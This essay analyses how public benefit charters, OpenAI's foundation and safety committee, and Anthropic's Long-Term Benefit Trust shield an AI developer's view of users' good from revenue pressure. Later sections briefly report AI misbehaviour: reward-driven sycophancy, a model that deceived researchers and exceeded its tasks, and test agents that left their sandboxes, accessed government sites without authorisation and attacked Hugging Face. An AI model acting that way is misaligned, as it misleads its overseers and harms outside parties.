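# Institutional safeguards that protect an AI developer's account of human goods from commercial pressure

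## What needs protecting and how revenue can change it

Institutional safeguards are legal and organisational arrangements that should keep a company to its stated purposes when it could make more money by abandoning them. Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, need them for an unusual reason: they train their products to act on some view of what is good for people. A chatbot may talk with a lonely teenager, or with someone who wants praise for a bad business plan. Whether it tends to be kind or blunt, and whether it prolongs the conversation or lets it end, depends largely on its developer's choices. The developer also earns money from how people use the chatbot. What is good for users is usually good for revenue too, since people pay for help that benefits them, but the two conflict when people will pay for, or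 keep returning to, something that harms them.

A developer's *account of goods* is what it takes to be good for the people its models affect. An outsider can find this account in written texts, but also in other places.

### Where an account of goods is found

A developer's account of human goods is easiest to find in its value specification, a published document that states how the developer wants its models to behave and why. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

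The reward signals used in training contain a second version of the account. Once a model has learned to predict text, the developer has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. The scores may come from paid raters, from another model that grades against written principles, or from users who click thumbs-up. If raters prefer agreement, the model learns to agree, whatever the developer wrote about honesty in the specification.

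The metrics a company uses to judge an update also need protecting. Developers commonly give a new version to a random group of users and compare them with a group that keeps the old one. Someone chooses which metrics to compare and which of them can block a release. Engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product, are easy to collect and nearly always included. A measure of whether users are better off is harder to build, and a company may not have one.

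Product defaults are how the chatbot behaves when the user changes no settings, including whether it remembers earlier conversations, ends its answers with a question that invites another turn, or suggests a break after three hours. Launch decisions, such as OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, determine which products exist and who they are for.

A company short of revenue can change the reward signals, metrics, defaults and launches without editing the specification. It also has good reason to leave the specification alone, because journalists and researchers read it. Changing the text would hurt the company's reputation and wouldn't bring in revenue by itself. Reward signals can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, even while the published specification forbids this. This happened with an update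 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

OpenAI's decision to launch advertising shows the same shift. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ads in a chatbot "unsettling" and promised them only as a "last resort". ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Landymore treats this as a betrayal, which seems a little strong, since OpenAI could answer that its losses had made the last resort necessary. Still, this is the sequence to look for, in which a company states a view, comes to need money, and then launches a product that conflicts with that view.

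### An invented update

Suppose a company has 500 million weekly users, 80% of whom return the following week. Its engineers build an update that makes the assistant warmer and better at recalling what a user said last month. They give it to a million users and compare them with a million others. The share who return rises from 80% to 81.6%. The company also surveys 20,000 people in each group about emotional dependence, with items such as "I would rather tell the assistant about my day than tell a friend". The share who score above the survey's threshold rises from 1.5% to 1.8%.

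Across all users, 8 million more people return each week and 1.5 million more cross the dependence threshold. If a weekly user brings in an average of $20 a year, the update is worth $160 million a year. That figure is too low because retention compounds. If everyone has the same chance *r* of returning each week, the average unbroken run of use lasts 1/(1 − *r*) weeks, which is 5 weeks at 80% and about 5.4 at 81.6%. With a steady inflow of new and lapsed users, the company eventually has nearly 9% more weekly users, worth about $870 million a year.

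The engineer who ran the test could object to the update, though this would somewhat hurt her standing. A well-being team could stop it if a rule lets the team veto updates as well as discuss them. The chief executive could stop it too, but would then have to explain the decision to investors. The directors have the power to stop it, but people rarely bring routine updates to a board. A regulator might act a year later if it learned of the survey. Users can't act because they don't know about the survey.

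The evidence for the retention gain is also stronger than the evidence on dependence. Server logs record every return, so the gain is nearly 29 standard errors from zero and nobody will dispute it. The dependence result rests on 360 people against 300, a difference about 2.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.55 percentage points. A statistician would take that seriously, but a product manager with a target to meet could honestly reply that it may be noise, that the questionnaire measures fondness and not harm, and that it makes sense to ship now and keep watching. A survey ten times as large would settle whether the result is noise, but each month spent waiting for it would forgo about $13 million, even on the lower estimate.

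All this time the company's value specification may contain a line against encouraging reliance that users would not endorse on reflection.

### The size of the pressure

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its revenue a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million; excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, its margin was 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The two companies count sales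 through partners differently, so their revenues are not exactly comparable. Both face far larger bills ahead. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). It cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the $630 billion in computing contracts examined in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). OpenAI planned in July to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, and projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). For the contracts OpenAI has disclosed, an analyst at the broker Bernstein estimated $614 billion of spending by 2030, as reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

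Next to these sums, the invented $160 million looks small, about a third of one percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. But a company ships many updates, and such gains quickly show up in the figures investors see. Landymore describes how OpenAI calculates annualised revenue from active subscriptions and a projection of recent usage, so a user who stays counts almost at once. Investors are watching closely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a public listing until 2027. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November. Asked about its flat revenue, OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, according to Landymore's article and Forlini's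 *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

The kind of revenue matters as much as the amount. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that sells ads can make money from an hour of lonely late-night chat. A flat-fee subscriber is most profitable when he renews but uses the service little. A business that pays by volume is buying finished work, and its employees' feelings about the assistant have little effect on what it spends. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, by Tully's account, so it probably gives up less revenue than a consumer company would by declining to use emotional attachment to keep people coming back to Claude. But it still has commercial temptations, such as enforcing its usage policies loosely. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found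 to be breaking those policies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. On first-half revenue alone that is roughly $0.8 to $1.1 billion, which gives some idea of what strict enforcement could cost.

Some financial pressures encourage a company to keep to its values. Nolan notes that Anthropic also warned investors that staff might leave if they come to feel the company is not living up to its values.

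### Five safeguards and four questions

Five kinds of safeguard might stand between those sums and the account of goods.

- A public benefit charter makes the developer a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who, under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), generally elect a majority of its directors through a special class of stock.
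- A published value specification gives outsiders a text against which to compare what the models do.
- Independent review puts a developer's well-being claims, its statements that a product is good for users or does not harm their mental health, relationships or development, before people whom the developer does not control.
- Law lets legislators, regulators and courts require or punish conduct whatever the developer's own view of it.

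The same four questions apply to each, and the warmer assistant shows why each of them matters.

1. Which decisions does it bind? A duty on directors does little about an update that no director hears of.
2. Who can enforce it? If only large stockholders can sue, the 1.5 million newly dependent users have no remedy, and the people who do have one may own shares that the update made more valuable.
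3. Who can change it? A veto that the chief executive can abolish on a Monday morning protects against careless product managers and not against the chief executive.
4. What can outsiders see? If the survey stays inside the company, nobody else can tell a safeguard that worked from a conflict that never arose.

### What counts as a test

A *costly test* is a decision in which the developer's account of goods favored one option and expected revenue or growth favored another. The warmer assistant is one, provided the company regards emotional dependence as bad for people. Removing flattery from a coding tool probably isn't, because programmers pay for correct code. A statement of intent isn't a test either, whichever side it favors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic used its prospectus to play down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That may be a forecast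 or the ordinary caution of a firm with shares to sell, and only a decision that put revenue or growth at stake would show which.

A safeguard *held* if, in a costly test, the developer followed its account of goods and the record shows that the safeguard was a reason. If the company withdraws the warmer assistant and its minutes show that the well-being team used its veto, the veto held. If the team objected while a newspaper was preparing a story and two large customers were complaining, the verdict is *held together with other causes*, since the veto might not have been enough alone. If the company ships the update even though the veto covered it, the veto *failed*. A safeguard is *untested* if no known costly test has reached it, or if the record of a decision has too little detail to show whether the safeguard played any part.

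A year without a visible conflict is only slight evidence that a safeguard is strong, as some made-up probabilities show. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one goes a year without a visible conflict 90% of the time, perhaps because staff do not bother to propose what it would block. A weak one does so 80% of the time, because staff ignore it and nobody outside finds out. After such a year, the chance that the safeguard is strong rises from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose the public learns of a case where doing the right thing would cost the developer money. The developer would do it 90% of the time under a strong safeguard and 20% of the time under a weak one, for reasons of its own. One good decision would raise the chance that the safeguard is strong from 50% to about 82%. A record of the developer's reasons matters because evidence that the safeguard changed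 the decision makes it less likely that the developer would have done the right thing anyway. The same arithmetic shows that the lack of a test is hardly evidence that a new safeguard is weak.

### What a safeguard can shut out

There is a serious case against too much insulation, because revenue carries information about what people value. Most of the 8 million extra people who return to the warmer assistant may do so because it remembers their allergies and has stopped asking them to repeat themselves. A developer that ignores their return loses one of the few signals about value that do not come from its own staff, and is left with the judgement of a small group of employees. Their questionnaire also has opinions built into it. It counts preferring to tell a machine about one's day as a symptom, but a housebound widower might call that the best part of his evening, and it is not obvious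 that a researcher knows better than he does what is good for him.

OpenAI has made a similar argument. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), the company announced $110 billion of new investment and named capital among the things it needs to give everyone access to its products. If access is itself a good, revenue that pays for it serves the account of goods, and a safeguard that blocks that revenue leaves some people without access.

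Neither point makes revenue a good basis for the decision. Revenue weights people by what they or an advertiser will spend, leaves out the friend a user no longer calls, and counts a dependent user's return the same as a satisfied user's. Developers can also learn what users want by asking them months later whether they are glad of the time they spent, or by offering the warmer manner as a setting and seeing who keeps it after reading a plain description of the survey. These methods have a weakness too, since someone who has come to depend on the assistant may sincerely report being glad of it. But they let developers consider users' views without basing the decision on what those users are worth to the company.

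The verdict "held" therefore concerns only whether the account of human goods was protected from commercial pressure. A well-being team would receive it whether it blocked the update because it had good evidence of harm or because its members find such attachments undignified.

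## Checking the charter: public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A company becomes one by naming a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, commonly called its charter. The Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations* has eight sections, and the three most relevant here cover what directors owe, what the company must report and who may sue.

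### What directors owe

A PBC's directors must balance three considerations, including the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. A chatbot's users are plainly among those people, so a board that refused to look at evidence of harm to them would be in breach. But the law sets no weights. A board has no legal rule for deciding how many newly dependent users outweigh $870 million a year, and it can meet its duty to balance while giving those users very little weight.

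The standard for judging directors is even looser. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the invented update, the warmer assistant, somehow reached the board. The directors are informed because they read the survey and the revenue forecast. They are disinterested because none of them has a private stake in the outcome, and owning the company's stock does not count as a conflict by itself. A sensible person could approve the launch, since the evidence on dependence was uncertain and many users liked the change, so the board may ship it. The board could also withdraw it, and a stockholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly lose. A court would examine the decision process closely but would hardly review the choice itself. It is hard to think of a realistic decision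 about users' well-being on which a careful board would lose in court.

Directors who balance badly also risk little of their own money, though a court could still block their decision. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. A failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

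At least every two years, the company must also give its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement sets out the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore judges the company by standards it chose itself. The maker of the warmer assistant could adopt "people who use our assistant every week" as its standard and report the 8 million extra returning users as a success, even though some of them are dependent on the assistant. A charter may require the company to use an outside standard, obtain outside certification or publish the statement, but Delaware law does not.

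Companies may not even produce the reports. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, examined benefit corporations, other states' close equivalent of PBCs. It found that fewer than one in ten had complied with their state's reporting rule, which suggests that nobody was checking. These were mostly tiny firms in the early years of the form, so the figure is a poor guide to what a company with a large legal department will do.

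### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

In a large private company, the 2% rule prevents nearly all shareholders from suing. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is $25 billion. If 1,000 employees with $10 million of stock each joined a suit, they would still be $15 billion short. Only the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and a few very large investors qualify. An investor of that size would be suing over a decision that probably made its shares more valuable.

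A stock market listing lowers the shareholding needed to sue a large company. The 2% and $2 million thresholds are equal for a company worth $100 million, and above that size the $2 million figure applies. In a listed company worth $1.25 trillion, $2 million is 0.00016% of the shares, and forty people with $50,000 each could pool their holdings and file. At that valuation, listing cuts the required holding by a factor of 12,500, while also exposing the company to more pressure for profit. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and OpenAI has not listed.

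Even the lower figure is an extra requirement. Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation can sue on its behalf without a minimum holding, according to a casebook on H2O, a platform for open law textbooks. Stockholders who bring such a suit must also have owned shares when the board made the decision they are challenging, so an angry user cannot buy shares afterwards in order to sue. The court then applies the standard described above.

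Being a user does not give someone a claim under this law. Under an express provision of the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. A parent whose child was harmed might sue under other laws, for a defective product or for deception, but the company's PBC status would not strengthen that case.

### Giving the status up

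Until 2020, a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to drop its public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still has a section heading for the votes required for such changes and for appraisal rights, which let a dissenting stockholder have a court set a fair cash price for the shares. The Delaware General Assembly had included appraisal rights in the act that created PBCs. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), the section with that number covers only nonprofit corporations.

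Legislators mainly wanted to make it easier for existing companies to become PBCs, but they made it equally easy to stop being one. A company can now give up PBC status the same way it makes most other changes to its charter, with an amendment proposed by the board and approved by holders of a majority of the voting stock. Unless the charter requires more than that, the protection lasts only as long as the majority wants to keep it. At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the stockholder vote.

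The public may get little notice when a company drops its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation under Nevada law. In August 2025, CNBC reported from state records that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk had sued OpenAI a few months before May 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission for profit.

### OpenAI's board before the restructuring

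Because OpenAI began as a charity, its terms are much stronger than the Delaware Code requires. It was founded as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and from 2019 it did business through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled and that capped investors' profits.

On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed its legal power to do so. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

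The reasons for Altman's dismissal are disputed, though people often cite the episode as the moment when money beat the mission. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development, had led to the dismissal. On that account, no decision about human goods was at stake, and the episode is not a costly test. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said that May that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would mean that the board was trying to act as a safeguard and failed. On either account, a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff and the largest investor will leave with him, and no later change to OpenAI's charter has altered that.

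In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review that October. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The department is not a neutral source on its own influence, but OpenAI's announcement also credited its talks with the two offices. Investors wanted a conventional structure, so this was a real test of the nonprofit's control under commercial pressure, and that control partly held. It survived because charity law lets an attorney general act for a charity's beneficiaries, a role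 no official has for an ordinary PBC.

The table condenses a comparison from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which shows most clearly how much survived. Not For Private Gain is a coalition of former OpenAI staff and public-interest lawyers who opposed the change.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
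| Nonprofit's control | Runs the business | None beyond a minority stockholder's | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Nonprofit governs AGI (human-level AI) | Yes | No | No |

### The conditions of October 2025

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on conditions that OpenAI accepted in writing. The fullest public text of those conditions is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC must have the same mission as the foundation, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On safety and security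 issues, its directors may consider only that mission and are expressly barred from considering the "pecuniary interests of stockholders." This rule puts the mission first instead of balancing three interests, and nothing in the Delaware Code requires it.

The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee enforces the rule from day to day. It gained the power to delay launches in September 2024, when Altman left the committee, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Under the agreement with California, it can order safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend all of that board's meetings.

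Stockholders kept only the power to remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With the foundation holding 26%, and assuming that votes follow shares, the other holders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director against its wishes. If new share issues diluted the foundation to 15%, they would need about 78%. Either way, the foundation would choose the replacements.

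The PBC cannot rewrite its mission without the foundation's written approval, and the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. Several of the protections last only as long as the foundation holds its special shares, which it could decide to give up.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are responsible for enforcement. Delaware's represents the foundation's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, and California's can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. ChatGPT users are among those beneficiaries but can't bring that case themselves, so they depend on two elected officials who have many other duties.

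The people applying the rule matter as much as its wording, and the structure looks weaker there. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, so nearly all the directors supervising the company were overseeing a board they belonged to. OpenAI has since added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The agreement required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, may fill that place. He announced in September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee, and *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) mentions no seat at the PBC. The statement also says that the AI industry, including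 OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, which suggests that OpenAI did not pick him simply to approve its decisions.

The foundation also has money at stake. Its shares are worth close to $200 billion, so a 1% rise in OpenAI's value adds nearly $2 billion to its endowment. Its warrant pays out only if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain's lawyers fear will lead it to favour speed. The mission-only rule also has a gap that would be hard to close by redrafting. Directors must not consider stockholders' returns, but they may sincerely believe that OpenAI has to stay ahead, and therefore well funded, to make AGI go well. They would then consider revenue as a means to the mission.

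### Does users' well-being count as "safety and security"?

If emotional dependence is a safety issue, the mission-only rule applies to the warmer assistant. The directors then cannot count the $870 million as a return to stockholders, and the committee can stop the release. If it is a product issue, the ordinary three-way balance applies and the committee has no authority over the release.

OpenAI has never published how it interprets the phrase, as Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in a review of the company's compliance. The agreement with California does not define the phrase. The details are in a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the foundation and the PBC, neither of which is public.

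There is a decent case that the committee's remit includes well-being. The agreement commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to "teens and others", in the paragraph right after the one on the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI itself treats some well-being issues as safety issues. On the day it signed the agreement, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released that September, mentions more consistent age-appropriate limits for users under 18. The mission-only rule also covers everything the committee's members do in that role. If the committee took up emotional dependence, its members would have to disregard stockholders' returns, and the PBC would have to argue that they had exceeded their remit.

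The case against rests on omissions in the paragraph about teenagers, which does not mention the committee, the mission-only rule or any power to stop a product. The paragraph commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures", which a company could do by offering parental controls while tuning the model for retention. In the safety overview, the line about under-18s is the last sentence of the last of seven points, and the other points deal mostly with cyberattacks, misuse and models that exceed their instructions.

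The strongest rule in OpenAI's structure probably covers harm to minors and failures in a mental health crisis. It may or may not cover a tendency to flatter adults or make them fond of the product, and it probably doesn't cover advertising, reminders and engagement targets. If so, the rule is weakest for the ordinary product decisions that revenue is most likely to distort. Publishing the contract between the foundation and the PBC would settle much of this.

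### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had held a model up on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. As of that September, the suit had not undone the company's restructuring.

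Kolter's testimony is stronger evidence than a press release because he was under oath and delaying a model usually costs money. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee. His words could describe either a few days' delay over missing test results or a month's delay over harm to users. The committee's formal requests therefore remain *untested* as protection for OpenAI's account of human goods against commercial pressure until someone publishes the reasons for them.

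OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like a better case. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, although the Associated Press called the decision a delay.

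The company took that decision, and the public evidence does not show that the committee had any part in it. In the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision after its own researchers raised concerns. An employee, head of safety systems Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont does not mention the committee, which may have ordered the halt, approved it or learned of it afterwards.

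OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A model that deceives its makers and ignores its instructions would also be hard to sell to customers such as banks. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch for the sake of safety, but it is little evidence of whether the company would hold back a model that customers would love and that would be bad for them.

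A committee can also act only on problems it knows about. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal tests had broken out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee before the attack. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

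They therefore rely on OpenAI's employees to bring them bad news. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee that colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Their letter, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. But if they are even partly right about their colleagues' fear, the committee could keep all its formal powers but learn of fewer occasions to use them.

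### Permission without compulsion

Outside AI, public benefit corporations (PBCs) have mostly had little trouble. Listed examples include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Veeva converted in 2021, eight years after going public, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour. That could mean that investors admire its purpose, or that they expect it to cost them nothing. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021), a study of early investment in PBCs, similarly found that conventional venture capital firms were willing to invest in start-ups of this kind. Companies that sell glasses or insurance don't often have to choose between revenue and their customers' welfare, so their records are little guide to how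 an AI developer's charter would fare.

Defenders of the form say it lets directors refuse offers that an ordinary company's directors may have to accept. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if its directors thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders. A PBC's directors could also have considered the effect on the forum. Ordinary companies face other limits too. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a measure that Craigslist's controlling owners had adopted to protect the site's community-minded culture from a minority stockholder, because the measure's purpose had too little to do with value for stockholders.

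These protections are real but matter most when someone wants to buy the company or challenge its control. Courts already give directors of ordinary corporations wide latitude over daily business. An ordinary board could withdraw the warmer assistant by citing the company's reputation or the risk of lawsuits, while the PBC form lets the board give the true reason.

Critics object that the form never requires a board to give up profit. This is nearly right under the Delaware Code, which imposes a duty to balance that almost any informed decision satisfies. The resulting discretion protects a conscientious board from its investors, but it also protects an indifferent board from everyone else. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. If the charter is the only safeguard, the result will depend on who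 is on the board.

A company can bind itself without new legislation. Its charter can make a failure to balance the required interests a breach of the duty of loyalty, which would expose directors to damages. It can also require an annual public statement and certification by an outside body. OpenAI agreed to publish annual reports, the first due around the end of October 2026, but it did so while two attorneys general were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring.

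## Checking who appoints the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's charter commits the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it said it was going beyond the public benefit corporation (PBC) form because a board that must balance such a purpose against profit can still favour profit nearly every time. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a PBC's directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, so the PBC form permits directors to consider the public but gives them little incentive to do so.

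Anthropic based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can often bargain for better terms, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expected AI to have very large externalities and thought the law did not yet adequately address them, so it wanted directors who answered to someone besides investors.

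This reasoning applies better to a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic than to a chatbot that makes its own users dependent. Users are customers, and Anthropic counted customers among those able to look after themselves. But the users of the hypothetical warmer assistant did not know about the dependence survey, so they had no reason to bargain. Anthropic also wrote that it meant the trust for "extreme events" and did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it saw little conflict between profit and the public good. The trustees may still act on users' welfare, because the trust's purpose covers the interests of everyone Anthropic's conduct affects.

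### A stockholder with nothing to gain

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who drafted the trust's original terms, gives the fullest description of them. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue an aim instead, and its aim mirrors Anthropic's own. It holds Class T stock, which lets it elect directors but is worth almost nothing as an investment. Corporate law gives stockholders power over directors, so Anthropic created a stockholder that does not profit when the share price rises.

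The trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their successors since then. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees, and they now also notify the board's nominating committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The company cannot veto these appointments. But a trustee who clashes with the company needs colleagues' support for reappointment within a year, and those colleagues hear the company's views before they vote.

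The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable. It could not easily withhold a survey of 20,000 anonymous users on either ground, but the trustees would have to know the survey existed to ask for it. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain major actions, such as the transfer of a highly capable model or of most of the company's shares. An earlier charter set the notice period at five calendar days for a transfer of shares carrying half the voting power. A change to Claude's conversational manner is not the kind of action these notice rules describe.

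A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, so its founding agreement must name someone else to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can enforce its trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. These are the parties the trust is meant to restrain. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf, but Morley and colleagues mention nobody with that role at Anthropic. This may be less worrying than it sounds, since a court would presumably step in only if the trustees broke the trust's rules. Still, users who think the trustees are too passive cannot enforce the trust themselves.

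### Seats that stayed empty

In 2023 the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. They were due to gain a second seat and then a third, which would give them a majority. Under the charter examined in Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the third seat was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and in 2024 it expected the trust to gain its second seat that July and its third in November.

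The trustees did not fill board seats as soon as they gained the right to. They appointed their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. Their appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, about 17 months later than planned, when the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave them four of the board's seven seats. Kreps resigned on 22 May, ending the majority after 38 days.

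His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a seat-by-seat account by a pseudonymous writer (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by appointing one person, but went at least four and a half months without doing so.

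Vacancies among the trustees are easier to excuse than vacancies on the board. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid a possible conflict of interest. Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. A disinterested trustee should leave over a conflict, and a careful search for a replacement takes time. One of the five places was empty again when Anthropic listed in November 2026. The trust can work with four trustees, but an empty director's seat is a more serious problem when the chief executive breaks ties.

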